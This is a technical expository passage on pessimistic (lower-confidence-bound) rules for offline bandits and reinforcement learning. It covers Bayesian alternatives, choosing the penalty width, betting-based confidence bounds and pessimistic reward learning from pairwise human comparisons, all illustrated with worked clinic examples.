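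The theorem compares certificates, however, and the action with the tighter certificate may have the higher average loss. Andrews and Chen discuss the decision whether to enrol a whole population in a job training programme, based on a normally distributed estimate of its effect. Let the standard error be 1 and α = 0.05. The rule with the best welfare certificate (the certified rule) enrols the population only if the estimate exceeds 1.645, while the greedy rule does so whenever the estimate is positive. If the true effect is 1, the estimate exceeds 1.645 in only 26% of samples, so the average loss is 0.74 under the certified rule, compared with 0.16 under the greedy rule. If the true effect is −1, the average losses are 0.004 under the certified rule and 0.16 under the greedy rule. If the two effects are equally likely, the overall average losses are 0.37 and 0.16, respectively.

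The recommendation also depends on whether the certificate covers welfare or regret. For regret, minimising the worst case over the usual two-sided interval gives the greedy rule for every α. Andrews and Chen's theorem therefore supports LCB only for someone who wants a guarantee about welfare.

It also does not identify a best confidence set. Many certificates can't be ranked against each other, because each is tighter on some datasets. Even a set that is empty 5% of the time and otherwise contains every possible θ has 95% coverage, but it would be a poor basis for a decision.

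A certificate is still useful to someone with a safe alternative. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, the established treatment has a loss of 0.5, and a hospital adopts a recommendation only if its certificate is 0.5 or lower. The hospital's expected loss is at most 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.525, because the certificate is wrong at most 5% of the time and an error can add at most 0.5. But this does not mean that 95% of the adopted recommendations are good. In the job training example, if the true effect is negative, the certified rule rarely enrols people, but it is wrong whenever it does.

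### Averaging over the posterior

The Bayesian approach starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible worlds, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. It then chooses the policy with the highest average return under the posterior. If the worlds are distributed according to the prior, no other rule has a higher average return, because the Bayesian choice has the highest expected return for each dataset and therefore the highest average over datasets.

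LCB uses only the unfavourable part of the distribution. In the first table, if the posterior mean of treatment B is 0.6, choosing A lowers the expected reward by 0.1. The Bayesian rule assigns B to everyone because it does not penalise uncertainty about B.

The earlier clinic example, with an established treatment that always scores 0.5 and ten drugs tried once each, shows how much the prior matters. We can express a prior about a drug as results from a number of imaginary earlier patients. The posterior mean is then the share of successes among the imaginary patients and the real one.

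| Imaginary patients per drug | Mean after a success | Mean after a failure | Bayesian choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success, 3 failures | 0.40 | 0.20 | Established treatment |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.67 | 0.33 | A drug that succeeded, if there is one |
| 3 successes, 1 failure | 0.80 | 0.60 | Always a drug |

The first prior matches the drugs' true average of 1/4 and avoids the greedy rule's mistake without any penalty for uncertainty. The second leads to the same mistake as the greedy rule whenever one of the trials succeeded. With the third, the clinic would choose a drug even if all ten trials had failed. When a treatment has few records, a prior pulls its estimate towards the prior's mean, which acts like pessimism if that mean is low and like optimism if it is high.

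A prior could also include the idea behind the coverage condition, that doctors tend to prescribe what works. Having few records of a treatment would then count as evidence against it, but a mistaken assumption about how doctors prescribe would also affect the result.

In an MDP, the Bayesian rule averages each policy's value over the models in the posterior. According to *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023), most earlier work on Bayesian offline bandits and reinforcement learning instead chose actions with the highest lower confidence bound (LCB). The paper's algorithm, BRMOB, directly minimises upper bounds on regret and can randomise between actions. The paper reports tighter guarantees and better empirical performance for linear bandits. BRMOB still controls regret at a chosen confidence level, so it is not the same as maximising the posterior average.

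Andrews and Chen also consider a decision-maker who gives weight to both a prior and the worst case. They assume that under the prior, a higher certificate means a higher expected loss. They also assume the prior is optimistic enough to favour adoption even when the certificate is slightly above the loss of the safe alternative. The best rule based on the certificate alone then either never adopts a recommendation or lies between the certificate threshold and the Bayesian rule. In the second case, it always adopts when the certificate is below the threshold. When the certificate is just above the threshold, the rule may adopt only some of the time, and less often as the worst case gets more weight.

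### How long the policy will be in use

All these rules treat the choice as final. If the clinic can observe new patients and revise its choice, trying B also provides information, whose value depends on how many patients are still to come.

If T more patients are to come, LCB can repeat an early mistake on all of them, because the treatments it doesn't use get no new records and their lower bounds stay the same. Sentenac and colleagues also define each lower bound as the highest value it has reached so far, so the bound of the treatment in use never falls, and a rule that always picks the treatment with the highest bound never switches.

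UCB makes the opposite mistake when T is small. Suppose the clinic knows that A's mean is 0.5 and has no records of B. Sentenac and colleagues' upper bound adds √(log(k/δ)/(2n)) to the average, where k is the number of treatments. If k = 2, δ = 10⁻⁷ and B's true mean is 0.4, UCB prescribes B until it has about 840 records of B. The table compares UCB's total loss in this case with LCB's when B's mean is 0.6 and LCB stays with A.

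| Further patients | UCB, if B is worse by 0.1 | LCB, if B is better by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | about 84 | 100 |
| 100,000 | about 84 | 10,000 |

With 100 patients, the two losses are the same. LCB is still the safer choice for a clinic that currently uses A, because it can't do worse than A, while UCB may give all 100 patients a worse treatment. With 100,000 patients, the loss from trying B is negligible compared with the loss from never finding out that it is better.

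Offline records of B would shorten UCB's trial period, since they count towards the 840. Sentenac and colleagues cite a result by Shivaswamy and Joachims that the total loss can stay bounded even if the amount of offline data grows only logarithmically with T. The algorithm by Sentenac and colleagues performs nearly as well as the better of LCB and UCB at every T, so a clinic that doesn't know how long it will use its policy doesn't have to decide beforehand when to switch between them.

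This advantage of optimism depends on feedback. If the clinic fixes its policy for 100,000 patients and never looks at their results, the total loss is 100,000 times the loss of a single decision, so a longer deployment is no reason to prefer UCB.

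## How wide the penalty should be

LCB penalizes each treatment by L/√n, where n is the number of records of that treatment and L is a width common to all treatments. Its recommendation can depend on L, which no dataset contains. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives L = √(log(2|A|/δ)/2), so choosing L amounts to choosing a failure probability δ.

Coverage affects the penalty only through n. If the best treatment has a share 1/C* of N records, it has about N/C* of them. L depends on δ and the number of treatments, and it grows slowly. With two treatments and δ = 1/N, the setting in Rashidinejad and colleagues' bandit theorem, L is 2.04 for 1,000 records and 2.76 for a million. L therefore rises by 35% while √n rises by a factor of about 32.

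When there are many treatments, much of the penalty's width offsets luck. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, illustrate this with treatments that all have a mean of zero, so the greedy rule's overestimate is the largest of |A| random errors. With 1,000 treatments, n records of each and a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest error averages about 1.6/√n, and Hoeffding's width at δ = 0.05 is not much more, at 2.3/√n. With two treatments, the largest error averages only 0.28/√n but the width is still 1.48/√n, so most of the width reflects the analyst's choice of δ.

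### A choice that depends on the confidence level

Suppose a clinic has 400 records of treatment A, with an average of 0.50, and 25 records of treatment B, with an average of 0.75.

| δ | L | Lower bound of A | Lower bound of B | LCB's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.480 | 0.426 | 0.454 | B |
| 0.01 | 1.731 | 0.413 | 0.404 | A |
| 1/N = 1/425 | 1.929 | 0.404 | 0.364 | A |

The lower bounds are equal when 0.50 − L/20 = 0.75 − L/5, which gives L = 1.667, or δ of about 0.0155. An analyst working at the 95% level prescribes B, and one working at the 99% level prescribes A. Both levels are conventions with no particular connection to what is at stake for the patients.

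Suppose A's true mean is 0.5, B's is either 0.4 or 0.6, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. With these counts, moving from δ = 0.05 to the stricter level, δ = 0.01, lowers the expected loss by about 0.00007 if B is worse and raises it by about 0.006 if B is better. The stricter level is therefore worthwhile only if the clinic thinks B is about 90 times as likely to be worse as to be better. A clinic with hundreds of rarely used drugs would have more reason to be strict, because each of them might have a high average by luck.

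### Minimising the guarantee

One way to choose L is to make LCB's guarantee as small as possible. The calculation below is an illustration based on the three-line proof, not a published theorem. Let n* be the number of records of the best treatment. If the intervals hold, the loss is at most 2L/√n*. They fail with probability at most 2|A|e^(−2L²), and a failure costs at most 1. The expected loss is therefore at most

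2L/√n* + 2|A|e^(−2L²).

Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero gives

L² = ½ log(4|A|L√n*).

(This equation also has a solution near zero, which maximises the bound locally. The larger solution is the minimum.) At the minimum, δ = 1/(2L√n*). For two treatments, the results are:

| Records of the best treatment, n* | L | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.42 | 0.070 |
| 400 | 1.67 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 1.92 | 0.0026 |
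| 1,000,000 | 2.21 | 0.0002 |

The penalty should be narrower when the best treatment has fewer records, even though scarce data are usually a reason for caution. Widening the penalty by a given amount adds more to 2L/√n* when n* is small, but it reduces the probability of failure by the same amount whatever n* is.

The clinic can't use the formula directly, because n* is the count of the best treatment and the clinic doesn't know which treatment that is. L is about 1.671 if the clinic assumes A is best and about 1.421 if it assumes B is best. In each case, LCB chooses the treatment the clinic assumed was best.

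Using the smaller count would guard against both possibilities, and it selects B here. But then the least-used treatment sets the width for all the others, even if it has only one record. The guarantee is useless in that case, as it was when Xiao and colleagues took the worst case over fixed counts.

The choice of A is also fragile. At L = 1.671, the two lower bounds differ by less than 0.001. The proof can be sharpened slightly, because it needs the upper end of the interval only for the best treatment and the lower end only for the others, which makes |A| possible failures instead of 2|A|. Replacing 2|A| by |A| in the bound reduces L from 1.671 to 1.553, and LCB then chooses B even if A is assumed to be best.

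The guarantee hardly changes over this range. If A is best, the guarantee is 0.198 at δ = 0.05 and 0.183 at δ = 0.01, and its minimum is 0.182. These differences are too small to justify one treatment over the other, especially because the bound counts every failure as a loss of a full point, while most failures are slight when there are many records.

### No single width for every level of coverage

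The width also determines how much the averages affect LCB's choice. At L = 0, LCB is the greedy rule. When L is large enough, differences in the penalties outweigh any difference in the averages, so LCB chooses the treatment with the most records.

The most-prescribed rule's expected loss falls exponentially in N when C* is below 2, but when C* is above 2 the rule can fail no matter how many records there are. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single choice of δ, even one that depends on N, lets LCB match the best rate in both cases. Their proof uses two bandits, each with two treatments.

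In one bandit, C* is 1.5. The best treatment always scores 1/2 and has two-thirds of the data. The other scores 1 with probability 1/2 − g and 0 otherwise. LCB chooses it if its average is high enough by luck to make up for its larger penalty. For a suitable g, the expected loss is at least a constant times

min(L/N, 1/√N) · exp(−32L²).

For this to fall exponentially in N, as the most-prescribed rule's loss does, L must grow in proportion to √N. Even a slower rate such as exp(−√N) requires L to grow as a power of N.

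In the other bandit, C* is 6. The best treatment has a sixth of the data and scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the other treatment always scores 1/2 − g. The best treatment now has the larger penalty, so a wide penalty makes LCB choose the wrong treatment. For a suitable g, the expected loss is at least a constant times min(1, L/√N). L can therefore grow only logarithmically if LCB is to keep the rate √(C*/N) up to logarithms. If L grows in proportion to √N, the expected loss does not go to zero.

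(The proof writes the penalty as √(L/n), so its L is the square of the width used here. The main text of the paper defines L once as a square root and once as a logarithm, and the formulas above follow the proof.)

The table gives the approximate expected loss on each of the two bandits, at the value of g that makes the loss largest, assuming that each treatment has its average number of records and that errors are roughly normal.

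| Width L | C* = 1.5, N = 1,000 | C* = 1.5, N = 100,000 | C* = 6, N = 1,000 | C* = 6, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(log(4N)/2), from δ = 1/N | 0.0006 | 0.00003 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| 0.6√N | below 10⁻¹⁰ | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When C* is 1.5, the logarithmic width is far from optimal in ratio terms, but it loses less than a thousandth of a point. The wider penalty loses half a point when C* is 6, and more data doesn't reduce that loss. A clinic that doesn't know C* therefore has good reason to use the logarithmic width, even though, by the theorem, it isn't optimal at every C*.

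The conflict disappears with two or more kinds of patient, because no rule can then guarantee a loss much smaller than S/N. LCB no longer has to match an exponentially small loss, so a width of order √(log N) is enough.

### Constants chosen for proofs

A penalty can have the right growth rate and still be far too large to use. Rashidinejad and colleagues' penalty for contextual bandits contains the constant 2000. With ten kinds of patient, ten treatments and δ = 0.01, it falls below 1 only after about 19,800 records of one treatment for one kind of patient. Hoeffding's inequality gives valid intervals with 1/2 in place of 2000, and the penalty then falls below 1 after five records.

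The constant 2000 in L² = 2000 log(2S|A|N) comes from the argument for near-expert data. For kinds of patient whose best treatment dominates the records, the proof requires the chance of a wrong choice to be at most about N⁻¹⁰. One step shows that a rare treatment has unexpectedly many records with probability at most exp(−L²/200), which equals (2S|A|N)⁻¹⁰ for this L². The resulting width is about 63 times the width from Hoeffding's inequality.

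With Hoeffding's constant, the 2b(a*) inequality and the resulting bound of order √(SC*/N) still hold, but the proof of the faster rate for near-expert data no longer applies. That seems a good trade for a clinic with a few thousand records.

Experiments may use much smaller constants than the proofs require, as the gambling experiment with VI-LCB did. The penalty is then a setting that happened to work in a simulator, and a stated confidence level of 95% or 99% no longer applies to it.

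### Wider penalties for reused data

The width also depends on how the algorithm uses its records. Jin and colleagues study linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features φ(s,a) of the state and action. Their penalty is

β √(φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a)),

where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records for the current visit. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the square root is 1/√(n+1), so β plays the role of L. For K episodes of H visits and a failure probability ξ, their theorem sets

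β = c·dH √(log(2dHK/ξ)),

where c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. A clinic can't compute this penalty without choosing c itself.

The factor H reflects the range of possible values. Part of the factor d arises because the algorithm uses the same records at every visit, so the value estimate for the next visit depends on those records, as in VI-LCB. The proof covers every value function that the algorithm might produce, rather than splitting the data, and the size of that collection makes β proportional to d.

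Using separate episodes for each step reduces β from order dH to order √d·H, ignoring logarithms. But each step then has only K/H episodes, which increases the penalty by a factor of √H. Jin and colleagues conclude that splitting is worthwhile when H is of smaller order than d.

With 100 features and 10 visits, splitting makes β ten times smaller, but the loss of data makes the penalty about 3.2 times larger, so the guarantee improves by a factor of about 3.2. With 10 features and 40 visits, β becomes 3.2 times smaller, but the loss of data makes the penalty 6.3 times larger, so the guarantee becomes twice as loose. Comparing values of β alone can therefore be misleading, because a smaller β can come with a worse guarantee. These comparisons leave out constants and logarithms and assume that the data cover all the features well.

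Jin and colleagues call their method minimax optimal up to factors of the dimension and horizon, and those factors are in β, which sets the penalty's width. They take the square root in the penalty, average it over the optimal policy's visits at each step, sum over steps, and divide the loss by the result. This ratio is at most 2β with high probability for their algorithm, and for any algorithm there is a linear MDP and dataset that make the expected ratio at least a constant. The lower bound confirms that the loss must depend on how well the data cover the optimal policy, but it doesn't show that the penalty has to be as wide as β.

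### Tighter intervals

Bernstein penalties depend on the variance of the scores, but when the count n is small, their extra term of order 1/n can be larger than the whole Hoeffding penalty. Some newer methods derive confidence bounds from a hypothetical betting game. Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025) use such a bound to choose among policies in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*.

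A gambler can test the claim that a treatment's mean is ν by starting with one dollar and betting a fraction b of the current money on each record. Each bet multiplies the money by 1 − b + bY/ν, where Y is the recorded score. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 1, and Ville's inequality implies that the chance of the money ever reaching 1/δ dollars is at most δ. Reaching that amount is therefore strong evidence that the true mean is higher than ν. The lower confidence bound is the smallest ν at which the gambler's money stays at or below 1/δ.

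The best fraction b depends on the data, so Ryu and colleagues use a strategy by Thomas Cover that spreads the initial dollar over all fractions from 0 to 1. After n records, the strategy has at least 1/√(π(n+1)) of the money that the best fixed fraction would have made. For 25 records, this bound is about 1/9.

The clinic's 25 records of B show how much this can matter. With δ = 0.01 split equally between the two treatments, Hoeffding's lower bound for B was 0.404 and LCB chose A. The table applies Cover's guarantee to three sets of scores that all average 0.75.

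| Scores of the 25 patients | B's lower bound is at least |
|---|---|
| All 0.75 | 0.556 |
| Twelve of 0.5, twelve of 1 and one of 0.75 | 0.525 |
| Six of 0, eighteen of 1 and one of 0.75 | 0.37 |

In the first two cases, LCB would choose B even at the 99% level, because A's lower bound can't exceed its average of 0.50. If the scores are nearly all 0 or 1, the guarantee is below Hoeffding's bound. The type of interval can therefore matter as much as the confidence level, and the analyst should choose it before seeing which treatment it favours.

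Ryu and colleagues apply the method to weighted rewards like those Swaminathan and Joachims used. If the old system prescribed a drug to 2% of patients and a new policy would prescribe it to all of them, each record of the drug has a weight of 50. Hoeffding's inequality would have to allow for weighted rewards of up to 50, whereas the betting bound needs no upper limit. For large enough datasets, the resulting regret bound scales with the standard deviation of the best policy's weighted rewards. Earlier bounds used the raw second moment, which is large even when the rewards barely vary. If the weighted rewards have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the square root of the second moment is about 0.81, eight times the standard deviation.

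The method requires a value of δ, but it has no parameter to tune to the unknown variance. Ryu and colleagues report that it outperformed existing selection methods in their experiments.

### Tuning the width

Researchers with a simulator can try several widths and keep the one whose policy performs best. Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that experimenters usually evaluate candidate policies by running them in the environment. But a clinic that can't experiment on patients has to choose the width from the same kind of records it uses to choose treatments.

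Choosing the width by testing policies on held-back records can amount to using the greedy rule with less data. The method computes a policy for each width from the remaining records and keeps the one with the best average on the held-back records. In the clinic with 400 records of A and 25 of B, every width leads to either A or B, so the method only compares their held-back averages. If a treatment has only one record, that record can help to select the treatment or to check it, but not both.

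Choosing the width whose penalised values best predict held-back scores doesn't work either. Subtracting a penalty b from an unbiased average adds b² to its expected squared error, so the expected error is lowest at L = 0. The penalty is meant to prevent a bad choice among many estimates, and prediction error for individual treatments doesn't measure how well it does so.

A clinic could instead apply LCB to the candidate policies, using their held-back results. The three-line proof then shows that, if the new intervals hold, the selected policy is worse than the best candidate by at most twice that candidate's penalty. With only a few candidates, the union bound widens the intervals only slightly. But the clinic still has to choose a confidence level for the new intervals, so it has moved the decision about the penalty's width to another stage.

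Estimating a policy's value from recorded data is harder in an MDP because the policy's actions affect later states. Off-policy evaluation methods, which do this, usually need their own function approximation. Lee and colleagues say that using them naively only moves the model selection problem to the evaluation method. In a 2025 survey, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, Yin, Wang and Wang nevertheless recommend evaluating a learned policy offline before using it. This is a sensible check on one finished policy, but it depends on the data covering what the policy would do.

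Lee and colleagues solve the related problem of choosing among nested function classes F₁ ⊆ F₂ ⊆ … ⊆ F_M. A small class may be unable to represent the Bellman updates, while a large one needs more data. Their algorithm, ModBE, moves to a larger class when the smaller one's prediction error is too high to be explained by chance. Apart from logarithms and problem-dependent factors, its regret is √(complexity/n), where the complexity is that of the smallest complete class. The same rate could be achieved if that class were known in advance.

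ModBE relies on prediction errors, so it can't choose L in the same way. It also assumes all-policy coverage, the condition that pessimism was meant to remove. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier proof that guarantees of this kind are impossible under the weaker coverage conditions used for pessimistic methods, even in contextual bandits. A guarantee is still possible for a single known class. The proof concerns function classes, so it leaves open whether a clinic could tune a width, but it shows that coverage of one good policy may be enough to learn with fixed settings without being enough to choose them.

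Another algorithm, BVFT, can tune other kinds of settings. But according to Lee and colleagues, its regret falls only as n^(−1/4), and it needs a stronger coverage assumption than ModBE. At that rate, halving the regret takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times as much at a rate of n^(−1/2).

Even without a reliable way to tune L, an analyst can list the treatments that LCB would choose at each width. The list is usually short, because a treatment appears on it only if its average is higher than that of every treatment with more records. In the clinic with A and B, LCB chooses B for any L below 1.667 and A for any L above it, so the decision depends on how much risk the clinic will accept. In the clinic with 1,000 records of an established treatment and ten drugs tried once each, a drug that succeeded in its only trial has the highest lower bound only if L is below 0.52.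 Under Hoeffding's formula, an L that small would require a δ greater than 1, so LCB chooses the established treatment at every confidence level.

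## Confidence bounds for rewards learned from comparisons

Every record so far has included a numerical reward. Many datasets instead contain only choices between two options, because a suitable reward is often hard to define. Developers use such data to train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reviewers compare replies to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward function to these choices and then train the model to produce replies with high reward under that function.

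Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft replies to patients' questions, and doctors choose between pairs of drafts. The question is the state s and the reply is the action a. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, assumes a true reward r* such that

P(a doctor prefers a₁ to a₀) = σ(r*(s,a₁) − r*(s,a₀)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If the rewards are equal, each reply wins half the time. The better reply wins 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, 88% if they differ by 2 and 99.3% if they differ by 5.

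Adding the same number to the rewards of all replies to a question leaves the comparison probabilities unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show how much better one reply is than another, but not whether either is good. These differences are enough to choose the best reply, but a lower bound on a single reply's reward has no meaning until the analyst fixes a zero point.

The usual estimate is the maximum-likelihood one, the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. It maximises the sum of log σ(reward of the winner − reward of the loser) over all comparisons. If one reply beat another in 75 of 100 comparisons, the estimated difference in reward is log(75/25), or about 1.10. If it won their only comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows, so the estimate is the largest difference the analyst allows.

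### A lower bound for linear rewards

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the reward is θ·φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) is a vector of d known features and θ is a vector of unknown weights. For a language model, the features usually come from the pre-trained network with its last layer removed.

Let xᵢ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two replies in comparison i, and let n be the number of comparisons. The matrix

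W = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

describes which differences the doctors judged, and how often. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂, made up of all θ with

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ(W + λI)(θ − θ̂)) ≤ f, where f = c√(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB²).

Here B is the largest allowed length of θ, λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible, c is an unspecified constant, and κ depends on the range of the rewards. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the comparisons tested often and long in the others.

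The pessimistic rule gives each policy the lowest value that any θ in the ellipsoid assigns to it, measured relative to a reference vector v. Let φ(π) be the average feature vector of policy π's replies, and let u(x) = √(xᵀ(W + λI)⁻¹x). The score is then

θ̂·(φ(π) − v) − f·u(φ(π) − v),

an estimate minus a penalty, as in LCB. The three-line proof also carries over. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy π̂ satisfies

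J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f·u(φ(π*) − v).

The coverage term u(φ(π*) − v) is small if the comparisons tested the differences between the best policy and the reference. As before, coverage of other policies doesn't matter, and any comparator can replace π*.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that when v = 0 and n is large enough, every rule has a worst-case loss of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) over problems whose coverage term is at most Λ. Their method matches this rate in d, n and Λ. The lower bound doesn't contain κ, so it doesn't show whether the loss has to grow with κ.

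### The cost of a wide reward range

If M is the largest possible difference between two rewards, then

κ = 2 + e^M + e^(−M),

which is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of σ between −M and M. (The statement of Zhu and colleagues' lemma has half this exponent, but their proof gives the formula above.) κ is about 9.5 for M = 2, 150 for M = 5 and 22,000 for M = 10. The number of comparisons in the guarantee grows as κ², so going from M = 2 to M = 5 multiplies it by about 250.

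Large differences in reward are indeed hard to estimate from comparisons. When one reply is far better, nearly every doctor chooses it, and the choices hardly reveal how much better it is. The weaker reply wins 0.67% of comparisons when the rewards differ by 5 and 0.25% when they differ by 6, so distinguishing these two cases takes many comparisons. But the bound treats every comparison as if it were this uninformative. If most pairs are close in quality, the actual error can be much smaller than the bound.

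Recent work on removing the exponential factor has mostly concerned online learning, where the learner can choose what reviewers compare next. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) addresses the problem in that setting. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this line of work measures regret in preferences instead of rewards and adds an exploration bonus. A clinic with a fixed set of comparisons can't explore, and *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the theory for the offline case as still relatively limited.

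### Which reply each rule selects

Suppose the clinic's drafts differ only in whether they use plain language and whether they name a likely diagnosis. The standard reply, which does neither, is the reference. Doctors compared the plain version with the standard reply 400 times and preferred it 240 times, so the estimated weight of plain language is log(240/160), or 0.41. They compared the version that names a diagnosis with the standard reply only four times and preferred it three times, so the estimated weight of naming a diagnosis is log 3, or 1.10.

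The table takes λ = 0 and f = 0.25, roughly the width that a standard large-sample approximation gives at the 95% level.

| Reply | Estimated reward | u | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain language | 0.41 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Diagnosis | 1.10 | 10.0 | −1.41 |
| Both | 1.50 | 10.1 | −1.02 |

The greedy rule selects the reply that uses plain language and names a diagnosis, mainly because doctors preferred naming a diagnosis in three of four comparisons. Even if naming a diagnosis lowered the reward by 0.5, doctors would prefer it at least three times in about 15% of samples of four comparisons. The doctors never compared a reply with both features to anything, so the estimate of its reward depends on the assumption that the two effects add up. The pessimistic rule selects the reply that only uses plain language.

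The width also affects which reply the pessimistic rule selects. For f below 0.12, it selects the same reply as the greedy rule, and for f above 0.40, it selects the standard reply. With M = 2, δ = 0.05 and the unspecified constant c set to 1, the theorem's formula gives f = 1.06, so the clinic would keep the standard reply despite 240 wins out of 400.

### Why the choice of reference matters

In an example from Zhu and colleagues with four replies and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9), the greedy rule can fail no matter how many comparisons there are.

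| Reply | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Reviewers compare a₂ with a₃ once and a₁ with a₂ in the other n − 1 comparisons. With probability 27%, a₂ wins the comparison with a₃. The estimated weight of the first feature is then positive, so the greedy rule picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. Its expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 for every n.

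Yet the maximum-likelihood estimate converges in the sense that its distance from the truth, weighted by W, goes to zero. Only one comparison tests the first feature, so the squared error in that weight is multiplied by 1/n in the squared distance. If the estimate is 1.4 instead of −1 and n is 10,000, this error of 2.4 adds just 0.024 to the weighted distance. The estimate can therefore predict choices like those in the data very well and still be wrong about the weight that decides which reply is best.

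The pessimistic rule with v = 0 avoids this mistake. Since a₃ has no features, v = 0 makes it the reference. a₄ differs from a₃ only in the second feature, as do a₁ and a₂ from each other. The many comparisons of a₁ with a₂ therefore show how a₄ compares with a₃, although nobody ever judged a₄. The coverage term of a₄ is close to 1, while that of a₁ or a₂ is about √n. With a valid width, the rule picks a₃ or a₄ and loses at most 0.1. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the loss of the pessimistic rule shrank, while the greedy rule continued to choose badly.

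This success depends on using a₃ as the reference. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which in their example is a₂ because it appears in every comparison. Relative to a₂, the only other reply with a small penalty is a₁, because a single comparison can't establish that a₃ is better. The pessimistic rule then picks a₁ or a₂ whatever the result of that comparison, and always loses at least 1. The greedy rule picks one of these two only 27% of the time.

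The theorem still holds with a₂ as the reference, but its guarantee is not useful because the coverage term for a₄ is about √n. Zhu and colleagues write that subtracting a constant vector v does not change the resulting policy. This is true of the greedy rule but not of the pessimistic rule, because its penalties, and therefore its choice, depend on v.

### What the comparisons must cover

Data with scores must include enough records of the best action, while comparison data must determine the difference in reward between the target policy and the reference. A reply that appears in thousands of comparisons may still be poorly covered if the doctors compared it only with replies that are unconnected to the reference.

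Suppose four replies share no features, and doctors compare A with B and C with D. Even a million comparisons of each pair would not show how A compares with C. To compare every reply with every other, a chain of comparisons must link them all. Longer chains add uncertainty. If doctors compare A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, and the choices are fairly even, the estimated difference between A and C is about as precise as one from 50 direct comparisons.

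Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to any class G of candidate reward functions and to comparisons of whole trajectories, which for the clinic are complete courses of treatment. This matters for neural networks, because Zhu and colleagues' bound for non-linear rewards contains an error term that doesn't vanish as n grows. Zhan and colleagues keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a tolerance ζ of the maximum. They then choose the policy with the largest

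min over r in this set of [J(π; r) − J(ref; r)],

where J(π; r) is the value of π under reward function r and ref is a reference distribution of trajectories. They subtract the reference value because the choices limit only differences in reward.

For each r, consider its error in the difference between two trajectories, meaning the true difference minus the difference according to r. The coverage coefficient C_pref is the largest ratio, over r in G, between the average error when one trajectory comes from the target policy and the other from the reference, and the root mean square error over the recorded pairs. (If every such ratio is negative, C_pref is zero.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss relative to the target policy is at most a constant times

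C_pref · κ · √(log(|G|/δ)/n)

for a finite class. For infinite classes, a measure of complexity replaces |G|. For linear rewards, this recovers Zhu and colleagues' result up to logarithmic factors.

If the target is the reference, C_pref is zero, so the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference whenever the set contains the true reward, even with few comparisons. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using one of the distributions that produced the recorded trajectories as the reference. This would give the clinic the kind of guarantee that relative pessimism gives for data with scores, but the clinic would still need good coverage to compete with a better policy. Finding the worst reward function for every policy is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the likelihood constraint with a penalty in practice.

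### Comparing whole courses of treatment

Each comparison of two courses of treatment yields a single choice, which has to provide information about every visit in them. Suppose patients receive drug A or B at each of two visits. Each doctor always prescribes the same drug, so half of the recorded courses are AA and half are BB. Half of the patients receive A at each visit, so every course has a per-visit coverage coefficient of 2. But even unlimited comparisons of AA with BB don't show whether AB would be better than either.

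Zhan and colleagues prove that, in general, a bound on per-visit coverage doesn't guarantee that the loss shrinks with more data, even when the true reward is a sum of rewards for individual visits. Their own guarantee holds if the data cover whole trajectories, but with random actions over 20 visits, the coefficient for whole trajectories can be about a million, compared with 2 for individual visits.

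Ren and Xie (2026) nevertheless require only per-visit coverage in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They assume that one policy generated all trajectories and that its choice at each visit depends only on the current state. This rules out the clinic where the only courses are AA and BB. If doctors there chose independently at each visit, all four courses would appear, and the comparisons would separate the effects of the two visits.

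The key step is an inequality from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), which a later paper improved. Let g be the error in the estimated reward at each visit. Then

(average total of g under π)² ≤ H·C^π · (mean square total of g in the data),

where C^π is the largest per-visit coverage ratio over all H visits. With H = 20 and C^π = 2, the factor is 40 instead of a million. Applied to Zhan and colleagues' coefficient, with a recorded distribution as the reference, the same inequality gives C_pref ≤ √(H·C^π) for data of this kind.

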